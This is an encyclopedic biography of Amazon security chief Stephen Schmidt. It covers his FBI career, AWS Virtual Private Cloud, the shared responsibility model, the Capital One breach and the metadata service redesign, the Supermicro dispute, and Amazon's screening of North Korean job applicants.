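# Stephen Schmidt: from the FBI to chief security officer of Amazon

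## From FBI technical work to Amazon's cloud

Stephen Schmidt, usually known as Steve, is the chief security officer of Amazon, the American retail and technology company. He came to Amazon from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), helped to build one of the basic products of its cloud business, and then ran that business's security for about twelve years. He is neither the American political strategist Steve Schmidt nor a relation in any professional sense of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. His posts, with the dates that the evidence supports, are:

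- **Until about the end of 2007:** senior executive at the FBI, in three technical posts with no published dates.
- **From about the start of 2008:** leader of an engineering team at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia, which built a product called Virtual Private Cloud.
- **2010 to early 2022:** chief information security officer of AWS.
- **Since early 2022:** chief security officer of all Amazon.

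AWS is Amazon's cloud business. It rents out computing power, storage and software over the internet, so customers don't have to buy and run their own machines. Pender (2009), in *Amazon Releases Virtual Private Cloud*, compared this to an electricity supply, since customers pay only for what they use. Two of the oldest AWS services are S3, which stores files, and Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2), which rents out servers and launched in 2006. AWS is now a business of roughly $150 billion a year, according to Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns*.

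The renting works because one physical computer can act as several. Software divides it into "virtual machines", each of which behaves like a separate computer controlled by whoever rents it. Two unrelated customers may therefore have their programs running on the same hardware, and much of cloud security is making sure neither can reach the other.

A chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for protecting an organisation's data and computer systems. According to Amazon, at AWS that covers the cloud infrastructure, the data of AWS's customers, and the data of those customers' own customers. A chief security officer (CSO) has a wider job. According to HumanX's *Steve Schmidt*, Schmidt's teams at Amazon handle physical security, regulatory programmes, information security and security engineering. In AWS's *Right-Sizing Security Across Amazon Businesses* (2025), Schmidt says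 he combines physical and information security because adversaries who cannot break into a system from outside send people to get the information instead.

### Three technical posts at the FBI

The fullest official biography is Billington CyberSecurity Summit's *Stephen E. Schmidt*, which dates from his years as CISO. It lists three FBI posts: acting chief technology officer, section chief responsible for technical collection and analysis platforms, and section chief over the parts of the Cyber Division that analysed computer and network intrusions. RSA Conference's *Stephen Schmidt* repeats this list almost word for word, so the two pages are effectively one source, presumably supplied by Amazon or Schmidt himself.

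Schmidt served as the FBI's acting chief technology officer, but the biographies do not give the dates of his term. An FBI biography of Jerome "Jack" Israel, who took the post in August 2004, describes the job as exploring new technology and strengthening the engineering of the bureau's computing projects. Israel developed, for example, a prototype for searching the records of several law enforcement and intelligence agencies at once.

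"Technical collection" means gathering evidence and intelligence by machine. The FBI's *Operational Technology* describes lawfully authorised electronic surveillance of telephone lines, wireless links and data networks, as well as digital forensics, which is the examination of computers and storage devices for evidence. A section chief for "collection and analysis platforms" would presumably have managed the systems that took in this material and made it searchable.

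More is known about Schmidt's post in the Cyber Division, where his area included analyzing malicious code and reverse-engineering intruders' tools. The division's large working units are called sections, and a later section chief told Federal Times that there were five operational ones. In reverse-engineering, an analyst studies a program's instructions to find out what it does without having its source code. Together with the victim's log files and recordings of network traffic, this can show how an intruder got in and what they took.

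The FBI's *Exhibit 300* (2007), a budget document, shows roughly the scale of such work. It covers the Special Technologies and Applications Office, which received hundreds of pieces of electronic media, analysed working copies and sent leads back to the requesters. The office had about $76 million for 2007 and aimed to process 90 per cent of its most urgent requests within one business day. The document does not name Schmidt, and although the work it covers resembles his descriptions of his own, this does not prove that he ran the office.

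Schmidt's listed posts supported investigations, with one technical team serving many cases, whereas a field agent investigates particular cases from a local office. In Senate testimony, the FBI (2017) described cyber-trained agents in every field office who go to a victim's premises as soon as an incident is reported, supported by computer scientists and analysts. The FBI's biography *Shawn Henry* describes the more familiar career. Henry, who became a head of the Cyber Division, started as a special agent in 1989, investigated public corruption in Washington and served on a SWAT team.

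Schmidt told Wright and Waldman (2022), in *Amazon CSO Steve Schmidt preaches fungible resources, MFA*, that in 2006 he was running an intelligence-analysis team. If American forces picked up a laptop in a cave in Afghanistan, the team compared its contents with everything in the bureau's intercept systems to look for signs of contact between people. He told GeekWire in 2024 that he had spent much of his career on Russian and Chinese counterintelligence, which involves detecting and thwarting foreign spies. That work left him interested in the people behind an attack, and he said hackers and spies are both motivated by money, ideology, coercion or ego. None of his three official job titles mentions counterintelligence, so the claim that he worked in it rests on his own account, though technical sections may well have supported such cases.

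The biographies and these interviews don't give the year he joined the bureau or the order and length of the three posts. They name no cases and don't establish whether he ever worked as a field agent. SiliconANGLE's *AWS : Assuring security in the cloud* (2013) lists his degrees in economics, law and computer science, also without dates.

### From customer to employee

The FBI first approached Amazon as a possible customer. The longest account comes from CJ Moses, a colleague of Schmidt's at the bureau who later succeeded him as CISO, in an undated interview that AWS published. For its counter-terrorism work, their group had to copy every piece of digital media that the US government obtained and check it against everything already known. Amazon's EC2 had just appeared, and it appealed to the group because a job that would take one computer a thousand hours could run on a thousand rented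 computers in one hour.

Some of the group arranged to meet Jeff Barr, who promoted AWS to software developers, on one of his visits to Washington. The talks immediately ran into a problem, because customers logged in to EC2 with the same name and password they used to buy books from Amazon, and the government would not protect counter-terrorism data that way. According to Moses, after six to eight months of discussion Amazon concluded that it could meet such needs only by bringing in people like them to help build the service. In December 2007 the group flew to Seattle expecting another discussion, but Amazon interviewed them for jobs. Three of them started work a couple of weeks later, sitting on beanbag chairs in a Virginia data centre.

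Schmidt tells a similar story about a different product, S3. His team kept running out of disk storage, saw S3 and asked Amazon to build the bureau its own version. Amazon asked whether they would rather join the company and build such systems themselves. They did not want to move to Seattle, so Amazon offered to open an office in Virginia. The two accounts are compatible, since an agency short of storage may also be short of processing power, but neither man told the story for publication until about fifteen years later.

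This account has little independent support. IT Brew's *Amazon CISO's amazing career journey* (2025) reports the talks over EC2, Moses's move in 2007, and the work Moses, Schmidt and the engineer Eric Brandwine then did to start AWS's East Coast office and launch Virtual Private Cloud. But the article draws on an interview with Moses, so it mostly repeats the account rather than independently confirming it.

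### A private network on shared machines

The new arrivals were engineers, and none of them joined as security staff. Their first product was Virtual Private Cloud (VPC), which gives each customer a logically separate network on machines and cables that many customers share.

The need for it arose from how EC2 first worked. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Update* recounts that in 2006 every rented machine received a public internet address, and customers could set rules to filter incoming traffic. A company used to keeping its servers on an internal network, hidden from the internet, could not rent an equivalent.

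Moses's team first tried virtual local area networks (VLANs), a standard technique that labels traffic so that one set of equipment can carry several networks. He judged that VLANs looked secure but would have failed at Amazon's scale or under heavy attack. The team started again and built an overlay network, which is defined in software and runs on top of ordinary physical equipment.

Amazon's patent *Providing access to configurable private computer networks* (Google Patents) describes how a customer uses a rented private network. The customer chooses its machines' addresses, arranges them in groups, and specifies which may communicate with each other and whether any may communicate with the outside. All customers' traffic travels over the same physical network, but each customer's machines deal only with the network that customer has defined. A virtual private network (VPN) connection,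 a secured link across the public internet, can then join the rented network to the customer's own, so that the rented machines work as an extension of its data centre.

AWS (2009) announced VPC on 24 August 2009 and promised that companies could extend their existing firewalls and intrusion detection to the rented machines. Willison (2009), in the software developer's blog entry *26th August 2009*, described VPC as a network of private EC2 machines completely isolated from the internet and from the rest of EC2. Taft (2009), in *Amazon Bridges Corporate IT with the Cloud via New Virtual Private Cloud*, reported that it began as a limited public beta, or trial version. According to Moses, all the web servers for Amazon's own shop ran on VPC by the last quarter of 2010.

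How much government buyers needed VPC depended on what they wanted to do. *Seamlessly Extending the Data Center* (2009), a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, counted government agencies among enthusiastic cloud customers at the launch, so some public bodies had managed without VPC. The case that agencies needed it is stronger for sensitive work. Moses recalled that the team asked what would have reassured them in their old jobs, and had in mind government bodies along with banks and health care. An agency that must keep its data apart from everyone else's can hardly use shared machines unless it can define and examine the separation.

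In the same announcement as VPC, AWS introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity on top of the password. This solved part of the bookstore password problem, which VPC did not solve by itself.

Schmidt's part in VPC is better documented than most of his early career. He has said that he ran the team, and Moses broadly agrees, describing the two of them as running VPC together. The Canadian patent record for the same invention lists six inventors, including Stephen E. Schmidt, Carl J. Moses and Eric Brandwine. Amazon filed the original American application on 10 December 2008, within a year of the group's arrival. The patent record is a legal document rather than publicity, and it supports calling Schmidt a co-inventor along with the five others, but it does not show who had which idea.

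### Which dates fit together

Because the Seattle interviews took place in December 2007, the group would have started at Amazon at the very end of 2007 or the start of 2008. That agrees with CRN's January 2022 report *AWS Gets New CISO As Stephen Schmidt Takes Amazon.com Role*, which calls Schmidt a 14-year Amazon veteran, and with Schmidt's statement later that year that he had spent 14 years in AWS.

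His time as CISO was shorter, because AWS at first had no security organisation of its own. Schmidt recalled working on VPC for about a year and a half before Andy Jassy, then the head of AWS, gave him the security job over his objection that security teams slow companies down. Counting from the start of 2008, that puts his appointment in mid-2009, somewhat before the 2010 date in his official biography. Moses's recollection may explain the gap. He said that he and Schmidt first helped to interview outside candidates, none of whom were suitable, and that the security team was formed in "2010-ish". According to CRN, Moses was deputy CISO from March 2010, so 2010 is a sound date for the new organisation, though the month of Schmidt's appointment is unknown.

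The end date of Schmidt's term is more certain. AWS says Moses took over as CISO in February 2022, so Schmidt held the post for about twelve years. CRN mistakenly called his next job CISO of Amazon.com; Amazon lists him as chief security officer.

In the business magazine Fortune, MacLellan (2023) wrote in *Think like a hacker and play the long game* that Schmidt had been CISO at AWS for 15 years. That figure does not fit, because 15 years before early 2022 is early 2007, when he had not yet been interviewed at Amazon. Nine days earlier, in the same magazine, MacLellan (2023) had written in *Amazon’s chief security officer says these are the 6 questions* that he "spent 15 years at AWS", without mentioning how long he was CISO. Most likely, his total time at Amazon, which had passed 15 years by the autumn of 2023, was mistaken for his time in one post. Schmidt has added to the confusion. In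 the 2025 AWS interview, he quoted people as remarking that he had been in his position for 16 years, which is how long he had worked at Amazon, not how long he had held any one job there.

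## AWS security chief, 2010 to 2022: dividing responsibility with customers

When a company rents servers from AWS, either AWS or the company can cause a leak of the company's data. Much of Schmidt's public work as CISO was explaining and defending AWS's rule for deciding which of them is responsible.

AWS calls its division of security work with customers the shared responsibility model. AWS secures the cloud, while customers are responsible for what they put in it and how they configure it. According to AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*, the company's share covers the hardware, software, networking and buildings that run its services. The customer's share varies with the service. According to AWS's *Shared responsibility*, customers who rent EC2 servers must update the operating system, look after any programs they install and set the rules of the firewall that AWS supplies. With S3,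 the file store, AWS also runs the operating system, but customers still manage their data, choose how to encrypt it and decide who may read it.

Suppose that a medical clinic keeps scanned patient records in S3 and runs its website on an EC2 server that has permission to read them. The model would assign these failures as follows:

| What goes wrong | Who is responsible | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A thief carries a disk out of the data centre | AWS | AWS guards the buildings and hardware |
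| A flaw in S3's own software shows the records to another customer | AWS | AWS runs the storage platform |
| The clinic lets anyone on the internet read the records | Clinic | Customers set permissions |
| The clinic neglects an update, and an intruder reads the records through its web server | Clinic | Customers maintain their EC2 servers |

Blame is harder to assign when a design choice by AWS turns the clinic's small mistake into a large leak. Under the model, the clinic is still responsible because it made the mistake. Two US senators rejected this reasoning in 2019.

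AWS has also changed how it describes the customer's responsibilities. An older copy of its *Shared Responsibility Model* grouped S3 with EC2 as services for which the customer must do all the necessary security configuration. The newer guidance covers the two separately.

### Schmidt's early case for trusting AWS

Customers can check their own settings, but they can't walk through AWS's data centres, so they depend heavily on what the company tells them about its half of the security work. Barr's undated post *The AWS CISO on AWS Security* highlighted two of Schmidt's statements from a promotional video. One was "No hard drive leaves our facilities intact. Period." Destroying disks on site removes the risk that a discarded one still holds readable data. In the other, Schmidt said he ran security for the company but had no access to its data centres, because he did not need to be there regularly.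 Security engineers call this least privilege: people get only the access their work requires, whatever their rank.

In December 2014, Schmidt gave the Indian magazine CIO&LEADER a fuller account, which AWS reprinted in *A CIO Perspective on Security in the Cloud*. He said AWS reduced the number of people with access to customers' information every week, even as the business grew. If an employee had to do something by hand more than once or twice, AWS considered building a tool for it. Automation kept people away from the data and avoided typing errors, and Schmidt said he could never hire enough good security engineers to cover AWS without it. Staff used smart cards to reach networks holding customer data, because attackers often steal usernames and passwords.

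He also described unannounced inspections of every site, including buildings owned by other companies. Inspectors checked whether anyone could undo the screws from outside and whether a hole in a wall was big enough for a hand.

He also argued that because about one in 500 of the internet addresses in use led to Amazon, AWS saw attacks that a single company would miss. Stephen Orban, who introduced the reprint, agreed that AWS could spend more on security than he could as chief information officer of Dow Jones. Orban had been a customer, but he worked for AWS by then, so his support is not independent. Outsiders also cannot confirm the rules on disks and access from these statements.

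Most of this case concerned AWS's share of the responsibility. For the customers' share, Schmidt said AWS would show them what they could improve and give them a button to do it, whereas they were used to vendors who came and fixed problems for them.

### The CIA contract

In 2012 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) wanted an established provider to build it a custom copy of the provider's public cloud, which AWS did not normally sell (Wheeler, 2013, *Amazon Web Services, Inc. v. The United States*). The provider would install the copy on government premises and operate it for the intelligence agencies, for up to $600 million over the base period, according to *IBM-U.S. Federal* (2013), from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reviews disputes over federal contracts. AWS executives had previously argued that private clouds of this kind were not real cloud services, according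 to *CIA faulted for choosing Amazon over IBM on cloud contract* (2013).

The contract divided responsibility much as AWS did with its ordinary customers. For rented infrastructure, the provider would look after networks, storage, servers and the software that divides servers into virtual machines, while the agencies would look after operating systems, applications and data. The CIA got its own building and machines but remained responsible for part of its security.

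The agency chose AWS on 14 February 2013, although it put AWS's price at $148.06 million and IBM's at $93.9 million. The official who made the decision judged AWS's technical advantages worth the difference of about $54 million. IBM protested, and on 6 June GAO upheld part of the protest on two grounds:

- The agency had not compared the two companies' prices on a common basis for one sample job, which involved processing 100 terabytes of data.
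- After selecting AWS, the agency had let it weaken a promise about viruses. The original clause covered all software supplied under the contract, but AWS agreed to vouch only for software that it had developed itself.

The dispute over the virus clause was also about how to divide responsibility. GAO considered the change important because AWS planned to supply other companies' software and open-source programs as well as its own. The contracting officer testified that the agency would have objected if it had looked more closely.

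Judge Wheeler, who heard AWS's challenge to GAO's recommendation, ruled for AWS on 7 October 2013. He found that IBM had no chance of winning the contract, so neither supposed error could have harmed it. He also agreed with the CIA that the virus clause repeated other requirements, and noted that IBM had tried to limit its responsibility for other companies' software. Nextgov's *Judge rules for Amazon Web Services over IBM in CIA cloud case* (2013) reported that IBM would appeal, but the CIA and AWS were already carrying out the contract.

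The rulings show at most that AWS's security met the CIA's minimum standard, not how much Schmidt's teams contributed to the win. The CIA graded security only as pass or fail, and both AWS and IBM passed. AWS won on its technical approach and past performance. Its detailed security plan did become part of the contract, and Schmidt's organisation presumably contributed to it, as his earlier team had to Virtual Private Cloud, but neither GAO nor Wheeler names him. The award still gave AWS a useful answer to nervous customers, and one commentator told WRAL TechWire that it "undercuts the argument that the cloud isn't secure".

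### The Supermicro dispute

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese spies had tampered with servers made by Supermicro, a Californian hardware company. According to the summary in EnterpriseTech's *Supermicro* (2018), Amazon discovered this in 2015, when it found an extra chip little bigger than a grain of rice on the servers' main circuit boards. If that was true, the failure was entirely on AWS's side of the shared responsibility model, because customers can't inspect the inside of the servers they rent.

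Schmidt replied the same day, under his own name, in AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*. He answered Bloomberg's claims about Amazon one by one:

- **Amazon knew of malicious chips in servers from Elemental, a video-technology company it bought in 2015.** Schmidt said Amazon had never found modified hardware or malicious chips in Supermicro boards in any Elemental or Amazon system.
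- **An outside security review of Elemental had exposed the problem.** Amazon commissioned only one such review, he wrote. It found no altered hardware, and Amazon fixed all the critical problems it did find before completing the purchase. Bloomberg had never seen the review.
- **Amazon then audited its network and found chips in a Beijing data centre.** Schmidt said it had found none in any of its data centres.
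- **Amazon sold its Chinese equipment to a partner, Sinnet, to get rid of the servers.** He replied that Sinnet had owned the data centres from the start, and that new Chinese regulations had required the transfer of equipment.
- **Amazon helped a government investigation.** He said it had taken part in none.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *The Big Hack* included Amazon's separate emailed denial, and Bloomberg stood by its reporting. That December, Business Insider (2018) quoted an earlier statement in which Bloomberg said its reporters and editors had vetted the story thoroughly. Apple, which Bloomberg had also named as a victim, denied the story too, and Data Center Knowledge's *Apple, AWS CEOs Say Bloomberg Should Retract the Spy Chip Story* covered Apple's and Amazon's calls for a retraction.

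Later evidence from outside Amazon mostly favoured the denials. Supermicro (2018) told customers that December that an investigations firm had found no malicious hardware in a representative sample of its boards, including the type shown in the article. *Super Micro says review found no malicious chips in motherboards* (Menn, 2018) identified the firm as Nardello. Supermicro had commissioned the test, and clean samples cannot rule out tampering with other boards. Graham Cluley's *Supermicro says independent investigation found no spy chips on its motherboards* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, also backed Amazon and Apple. Neither agency had Supermicro's commercial interest. Yossi Appleboum, a named source for Bloomberg's follow-up story, complained about how Bloomberg had used his findings, according to ServeTheHome's *Bloomberg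 Sources Raise Questions*. He said he had told Bloomberg that the tampering he knew of affected many vendors.

Bloomberg published its fullest defence, *The Long Hack* (Robertson and Riley, 2021), in February 2021. Robertson and Riley drew on interviews with more than 50 people and argued that the 2018 article had captured only part of a longer history. They wrote that American officials had known about several kinds of tampering with Supermicro products and had kept it secret to study China's methods. Some witnesses now gave their names. Mukul Kumar, a former security chief at the chip designer Altera, recalled an unclassified briefing in 2015 about an unauthorised chip sending signals to China. Mike Janke, an adviser to two security companies, said the companies had confirmed the added chips by examining boards.

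This was more than Bloomberg had offered before, but still largely second-hand. Kumar's company did not use Supermicro products, and Janke was passing on what the two companies had told him. Robertson and Riley acknowledged that no customer had confirmed finding a malicious chip. Hackett (2021) remained sceptical in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, and Supermicro (2021) again rejected the allegations.

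Official secrecy might explain why Supermicro knew nothing, but it is a much weaker explanation for Schmidt's denial, because Bloomberg had originally reported that Amazon itself found the chips. Kumar and Janke described government warnings and tests on boards, but neither described a discovery at Amazon. The evidence up to 2021 favors Schmidt's account of what happened at Amazon over Bloomberg's. His rebuttal could not settle whether someone tampered with Supermicro boards elsewhere.

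### How the Capital One breach worked

On 29 July 2019 (Warren, 2019), the American bank Capital One announced that an intruder had taken customers' personal information, including some Social Security numbers. The breach affected about 100 million Americans, and the FBI arrested a former AWS engineer over it.

Capital One stored the data in S3 and used a web application firewall, a program that screens requests to a website. A mistake in the firewall's settings let an outsider make it forward a request to an internal system, an attack known as server-side request forgery (SSRF).

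The internal system in this case was EC2's metadata service. Every rented server can request information about itself from this service, as well as temporary credentials, which work like a short-lived password and let the server's programs use other AWS services. The service responds only to requests made from the server itself, which normally keeps outsiders away, but a request relayed by the firewall does come from the server.

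The credentials were dangerous because Capital One had given the firewall broad permissions. According to the criminal complaint, as summarised in The D&O Diary's *Is Amazon Liable for the Capital One Hack* (2019), the intruder used credentials for the firewall's account to list more than 700 S3 folders and storage containers and copy data from them. The complaint does not specify how the intruder obtained those credentials. The SSRF explanation comes from the security news site KrebsOnSecurity, and Schmidt also thought it likely.

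### Schmidt's letter to Wyden

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, wrote to Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, in early August. Wyden raised the possibility that if several organisations make similar configuration errors, the underlying technology may need changing, as reported by Asokan (2019), in *More US Lawmakers Questioning Capital One, Amazon*. Schmidt answered on 13 August. His argument, pieced together from the quotations in CRN's *Senators Urge FTC Probe On ‘Defective’ AWS Cloud Services In Capital One* and from CIO Dive, ran roughly as follows:

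1. The intruder got in through an error in a firewall that Capital One had installed.
2. Capital One had also set permissions that were "likely broader than intended", which made the damage worse.
3. The intruder probably used SSRF only after getting through the firewall, and could have reached the data in other ways from there. SSRF was therefore "not the primary factor".
4. AWS already gave customers clear guidance on SSRF and offered a firewall of its own that could block such attacks completely.
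5. Only customers know what they intend to do with the resources they control.
6. AWS knew of no other "noteworthy" SSRF compromise of its customers, although there might have been a few small ones that nobody had reported to it.

By this account, the breach was Capital One's responsibility under the shared responsibility model. Schmidt nevertheless promised that AWS would do more to help customers with their side of security. O'Gara (2019) quotes him as saying that AWS would scan the public internet for signs that customers had misconfigured their firewalls, "redouble" its efforts to help them limit permissions, and push for wider use of its tools for detecting unusual activity.

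### The senators' objection

Wyden and Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, were not satisfied, and in October 2019 they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, to investigate Amazon. They complained that AWS had left out a protection its competitors had built in, though they did not claim that Capital One was blameless. According to their letter, Google had included mandatory defences against SSRF since 2013 and Microsoft since 2017.

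The senators also argued that Amazon had plenty of warning. A researcher had publicly demonstrated the weakness in 2014, and they said Amazon had known of it since at least mid-2018. As evidence they attached an email, which The Hill's *Democrats call on FTC to investigate security of Amazon servers* also covered. In their view, Amazon had ignored an outside report and kept selling a defective product. They wanted to know whether this was an unfair business practice under Section 5 of the FTC Act, according to *Wyden and Warren to FTC*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office.

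An AWS spokesperson called the letter baseless and a publicity attempt by "opportunistic politicians", and repeated that the intruder could have used other methods. The FTC confirmed only that it had received the letter. The senators' accusation doesn't establish that Amazon broke the law.

Nobody, including the senators, seriously disputed Schmidt's first two points, that Capital One had misconfigured its firewall and granted too much access. His third is weaker, because even if SSRF came later in the attack, the attack may still have depended on it. If the firewall could only relay requests, a metadata service that rejected relayed requests would have stopped the attack. If the intruder had fuller control of the server, there may well have been other ways to get the credentials, as Schmidt said. The complaint does not describe how the intruder got them, so it is hard to choose between these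 versions.

Their real disagreement was over the fourth point. Schmidt thought it was enough for AWS to explain the danger and offer a defence, while the senators wanted AWS to switch it on for everyone. His appeal to what customers intend is a good reason for AWS not to rewrite their permissions, since a setting that looks careless may be deliberate. But hardly any customer would want AWS to give credentials to a relayed request, so the argument is weak there.

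On 22 August 2019, two other members of Congress, Nydia Velázquez and Katie Porter, asked the Treasury secretary to have regulators consider treating AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud as systemically important to finance (Rep. Velázquez's office, *Velázquez, Porter Urge FSOC Oversee Tech Giants*, 2019). Such treatment would have brought the three providers under closer supervision by the Federal Reserve, the American central bank.

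### The new metadata service

In November 2019, within weeks of the senators' letter, AWS released a second version of the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains its three main protections. First, a program must obtain a secret token and include it in every request for credentials. Obtaining the token takes a particular kind of request that misconfigured firewalls rarely pass on. Second, the service does not issue a token if the request carries a label that relaying programs commonly add. Third, by default, the reply containing the token expires before it can travel beyond the server.

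AWS said the token system would block the vast majority of the SSRF weaknesses it had studied. It also listed misconfigured third-party firewalls among the problems the new version addressed. That closely matches what happened at Capital One, though the announcement does not mention the bank. In effect, AWS conceded the senators' practical point that it could change its own design so that a customer's mistake did less damage.

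AWS called the first version "fully secure" and described the new protections as an additional layer. It left both versions on by default and recommended that customers turn off the old one when their software was ready. The delay was reasonable, since a sudden switch would have broken programs that relied on the first version. But customers who did nothing kept the old weakness, and under the shared responsibility model they were still responsible for it. In March 2025, attackers were still using SSRF successfully against servers that ran the first version, according to BeyondMachines' *Hacking campaign targets Amazon EC2 instance metadata via SSRF*.

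## Security for all of Amazon since 2022

Until 2022, Schmidt was responsible only for the security of Amazon's cloud business. The consumer and devices businesses had their own security chiefs. In January 2022, Amazon put those chiefs under him.

### The reorganisation

Andy Jassy, who had given Schmidt the AWS security job, became chief executive of Amazon in July 2021. In the 2025 interview with AWS, Schmidt said Jassy wanted to apply AWS's attitude to customer data across the whole company and have one person watching over it every day. According to CRN, Schmidt would report directly to Jassy and join the S-team, the group of senior executives who regularly discuss strategy with the chief executive. Three security chiefs would report to Schmidt: CJ Moses at AWS, John "Four" Flynn in the consumer business and Lakshmi Hanspal in devices.

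Amazon gives his title as chief security officer, though early coverage called the post "CISO".

The new organisation was structured like Amazon's finance, legal and human resources departments. Security staff would belong to one department but keep working inside the businesses they protected. Amazon told CRN that this would help its teams learn from one another, share their best tools and follow the same standards.

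Most of these posts have since changed hands. Chris Betz became CISO of AWS in August 2023, according to AWS, and Amy Herzog replaced him in June 2025. IT Brew's *AWS doubles down on IAM and network protection capabilities at re:Inforce* (2025) reports that Herzog had previously been CISO for several other units, including advertising, devices and entertainment. Hanspal had therefore left the devices post by June 2025. Moses remains a security executive at Amazon.

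### Why one department guards buildings and data

Schmidt's reason for a single security department is that adversaries who cannot break into computers send people instead. In his account, spies once had to enter a building to copy documents, then networked computers let them steal from a distance until defences improved. He says foreign states now want Amazon's own plans, such as those for satellites or robotic vehicles, as well as its customers' data.

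Schmidt gives the example of an intruder in an Amazon building. Guards can deal with an intruder in the lobby. But an intruder in a closet full of network switches, the devices that pass data between computers, may be tampering with the company's network, so the information security staff need to know. Schmidt worries about the hand-off between the guards, who know where the intruder is, and the network specialists, who know what the closet contains.

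Amazon built tools and procedures for passing such information on, but Schmidt said in 2025 that they still depended on experienced people. Someone had to notice when two events that looked harmless separately were alarming together, and no system could yet do that reliably.

The example is a good argument for sharing information quickly but a weaker one for putting everyone under one executive. Two separate departments could also agree on when to call each other, although a common boss can require them to.

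### The North Korean job applicants

The best public test of Schmidt's argument is a fraud by North Korean IT workers, who for several years have sought remote jobs at Western companies under false identities. In a December 2025 LinkedIn post, quoted in The Independent's *Amazon says over 1,800 North Koreans blocked from applying for jobs*, Schmidt wrote that Amazon had stopped more than 1,800 suspected operatives from joining since April 2024, and that applications linked to North Korea had grown by 27 per cent from quarter to quarter in 2025. The Independent reported this as a rise of nearly a third over the year, but growth at that rate for four quarters would multiply the number of applications by about 2.6.

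DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Amazon flags nearly 3,900 attempts by suspected North Korean operatives* that the count had reached nearly 3,900 a year later. That implies an average of roughly 90 attempts a month up to December 2025 and 175 a month since.

These are Amazon's own figures, and it is not clear exactly what they count. Schmidt's post refers to operatives, while Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon* describes the same 1,800 as profiles. One operative could use many profiles. The total also includes attempts to get in through contractors, according to HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025).

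The applicants usually work with an accomplice in the United States who runs a "laptop farm". The employer posts a laptop to an American address, the accomplice plugs it in, and the worker controls it from abroad. Schmidt described several signs that an applicant may be part of such a scheme, some of them in his post and others to Kell (2025), in *How Amazon’s CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers*:

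- **Phone numbers.** The applicants often write "+1" before an American number, where most Americans would write "1" or nothing.
- **Education.** Amazon has identified about 200 institutions that recur in their CVs.
- **Past employers.** Some are shell companies, properly registered and with a person ready to confirm the applicant's employment, but with no real business.
- **Online profiles.** Some applicants take over dormant LinkedIn accounts belonging to real engineers, or pay the owners for access.

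Schmidt stressed that a "+1" means nothing by itself. Amazon uses an AI model to search for combinations of such signs, and people then check the results. Its security team can see the CVs and other data that recruiters use. The company also verifies identity at several stages and holds more interviews in person. After hiring, it watches for unusual patterns of computer use. Schmidt also told Kell that Amazon's order to return to the office helps, because it is hard to use someone else's identity in person.

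At least one impostor got a job at Amazon, as an administrator hired through a staffing agency, according to heise's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans*, which draws on an interview Schmidt gave to Bloomberg. Amazon had sent a laptop to Arizona, and security software on it detected that keystrokes took about 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's servers instead of the normal few dozen. Amazon watched the worker for a few days, obtained the job application, found familiar patterns in it and ended the arrangement. Schmidt said the worker had not reached any relevant data, and that Amazon would have missed him if it had not been looking for North Koreans.

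Amazon says it has found no such impostor among its direct employees. That is hard to reconcile with Schmidt's remark to Kell that these workers write "markedly lower" quality code in the office than at home, though he may have been thinking of contractors or of cases at other companies.

American prosecutions support the general account but do not confirm Amazon's count. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, pleaded guilty to helping North Korean workers, and in July 2025 a federal judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison (Fortune, 2025). heise connects the laptop sent to Arizona with her case, which involved more than 300 American companies. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced action against further schemes affecting more than 70 companies, according to The Korea Herald's *US clamps down on N. Korean IT worker schemes* (2026).

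The Arizona case supports Schmidt's view of how to organise security. The agency had the application, someone in Arizona had the laptop, and only Amazon's software could detect the delay. A company that handles recruitment, equipment and network monitoring separately could easily fail to connect these facts.

It is much weaker evidence for Schmidt's history of espionage, in which better computer defences forced spies to change methods. By his account, the applicants mostly want wages to send home to the regime, so they are not necessarily spies. The spread of remote work explains their success at least as well. Some want more than a salary. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* reports that the security firm KnowBe4 hired a North Korean who began loading malware soon after his computer arrived.

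### One security chief per business, one set of measures

Amazon runs businesses as different as grocery shops and satellites, and Schmidt does not want to protect them all in the same way. A shop can tolerate losing an item from its shelves, but losing a satellite is much more serious. Each large business therefore has its own CISO, who is what Amazon calls a "single-threaded owner", someone whose whole job is one thing.

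Schmidt compares the businesses using common measures. The most important is vulnerability management, which means finding known flaws in computer systems and making sure they get fixed. He calls it the most fundamental security control that Amazon, or anybody, operates. Each month he reviews the figures for the whole company, and every business must calculate and present them the same way. This is partly to stop managers from dismissing small systems as unimportant, since intruders look for those systems.

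Amazon also runs shared tools centrally, largely to save money. Schmidt estimates that keeping one engineer on call at all times takes about seven people, allowing for holidays and other absences, so having every business staff its own version of the same system would be wasteful. Amazon buys commercial software for ordinary needs, such as protecting employees' laptops, and builds its own tools where its size gives it an advantage, as with MadPot, its network of decoy servers.

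When something goes wrong, staff write a "correction of error" review and ask "why?" five times to get from the symptom to its cause. Schmidt wants them to ask why a builder was able to make the mistake. If an engineer leaves a database open to the internet, for example, the first answer might be that the engineer chose the wrong setting. By asking further, staff might then find that the setting was confusing, that no tool warned of the danger, and that the safe choice wasn't the default.

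Almost all of this comes from Schmidt's own description in the AWS interview, which does not include Amazon's vulnerability figures. The common measure is also limited, because a business could fix every known flaw on time and still hire an impostor through an agency.

### Reporting to the board, and advice to other boards

Amazon's board has a separate committee for security, whereas at many companies security reports to the board's audit committee. Schmidt's reports to the security committee have three parts. One covers the same subjects every time, including vulnerability management. In another, he answers directors' questions about particular businesses or risks. In the last, called "current events", he discusses attacks on other companies that have been in the news and explains which past investment kept Amazon safe.

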